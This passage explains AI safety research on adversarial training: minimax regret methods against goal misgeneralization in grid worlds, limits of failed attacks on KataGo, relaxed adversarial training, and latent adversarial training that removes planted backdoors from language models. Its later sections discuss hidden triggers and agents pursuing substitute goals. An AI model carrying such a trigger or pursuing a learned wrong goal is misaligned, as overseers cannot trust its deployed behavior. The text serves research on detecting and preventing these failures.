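Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an adversary look for the informative levels instead. The adversary chooses levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than it could have earned. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) on a level $\theta$, the regret is

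$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average reward on a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret looks for the policy whose regret on its worst level is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta)$$

In a hypothetical example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. One policy always goes to the top left corner. Another goes to the cheese but gets lost in 2% of solvable mazes.

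| Maze | Best possible reward | Corner policy: reward / regret | Cheese policy: reward / regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

If 99% of the training mazes are of the first kind and 1% are of the second, the corner policy has an average reward of 0.99 and the cheese policy 0.98. Ordinary training would select the corner policy over the cheese policy, although a perfect cheese policy would beat both. The largest regret is 1 for the corner policy and 0.02 for the cheese policy, so minimax regret selects the cheese policy. The last row shows why the adversary should look for high regret instead of low reward. An adversary that looked for low reward could keep choosing mazes without a solution, from which the mouse would learn nothing.

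Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose that rewards are scaled between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value of its objective. If levels that distinguish the true goal from the substitute make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training mix, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the substitute goal and does badly after deployment. Training with minimax regret guarantees a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward after deployment. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can choose any level the agent will later face, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

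The experiments used three grid worlds. Two were mazes with cheese, where the substitute goal was to reach the corner or a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and the substitute goal was to collect keys for their own sake. The share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the substitute ranged from 0.001% to 10% of the underlying mix. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks and about 1% in the dish task.

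One regret-based method, a form of prioritized level replay, keeps a stock of levels with high regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to these levels. In the corner task, both methods trained the agent to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible reward was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

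In practice, the best possible reward is usually unknown, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on a level. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training with this estimate in the task with keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely opens all of them by chance, so the estimate is too low and the level seems to have little regret. The exact calculation avoids this problem, but it needs a program that can solve every level, which nobody has for full-size Go.

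The levels that the adversary selects also help a tester diagnose a wrong goal. In most cases, its selection contained a higher share of distinguishing levels than the underlying mix, so it had found situations where the two goals call for different behavior. High regret alone does not identify a wrong goal, because an agent that gets lost also has high regret. The tester still has to observe what the agent does, as Langosco and colleagues did when they counted deaths separately from missed coins.

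### Failed searches and relaxed adversarial training

As with attacks on images, a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may have been too weak or too narrow. For example, the separate search that found the long ring was too weak against KataGo after nine rounds of defense. After about 1,400 GPU-days, it won only 4% of games against this network at 4,096 visits. A tester with only that result might have considered the network nearly safe at this setting. But the last adversary from the nine rounds beat it in 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

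The mazes show how scope limits an adversarial search. When no initial training level distinguished the two goals, ACCEL could still prevent the agent from learning the wrong one, but only if its edits could create a level that separated them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. Without such edits, the adversary could not find a level that exposed the wrong goal.

Some inputs are also too hard to construct. An agent might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which a tester can describe but not calculate. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger developed an idea of Paul Christiano's for such cases. The adversary proposes a description $\alpha$ of a class of inputs instead of an actual input, and looks for a description with a high value of

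$$P(\text{input fits }\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behavior}\mid\text{input fits }\alpha)$$

Training then penalizes the agent according to this value. The first factor is how likely such inputs are in deployment. The second is hard to estimate because nobody can run the agent on an input that hasn't been constructed. An overseer would have to infer the agent's behavior from its internal workings, so the method depends on how well people or their tools can interpret them.

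Latent adversarial training is a simpler relative that researchers have already tested. It perturbs the network's internal activations instead of its input. If $f$ is the first part of the network and $h$ the rest, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker may be able to produce the internal state that a hidden trigger would cause without finding the trigger. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) trained image classifiers and language models against perturbations to their internal states. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this usually improved both accuracy on clean data and robustness to kinds of attack not used in training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri,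 Ewart and colleagues, 2024) directed the perturbations toward specific harmful responses, which helped remove planted backdoors from language models even though the training did not use the trigger.

Planted backdoors give researchers a known failure to check against, but a goal that an agent learned by itself may be stored differently. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent training for Go because finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, but they did not test either method. A successful latent attack is also less conclusive than the legal moves that defeated KataGo, which anyone can replay, because the internal state it creates might not be one that any real input can produce.
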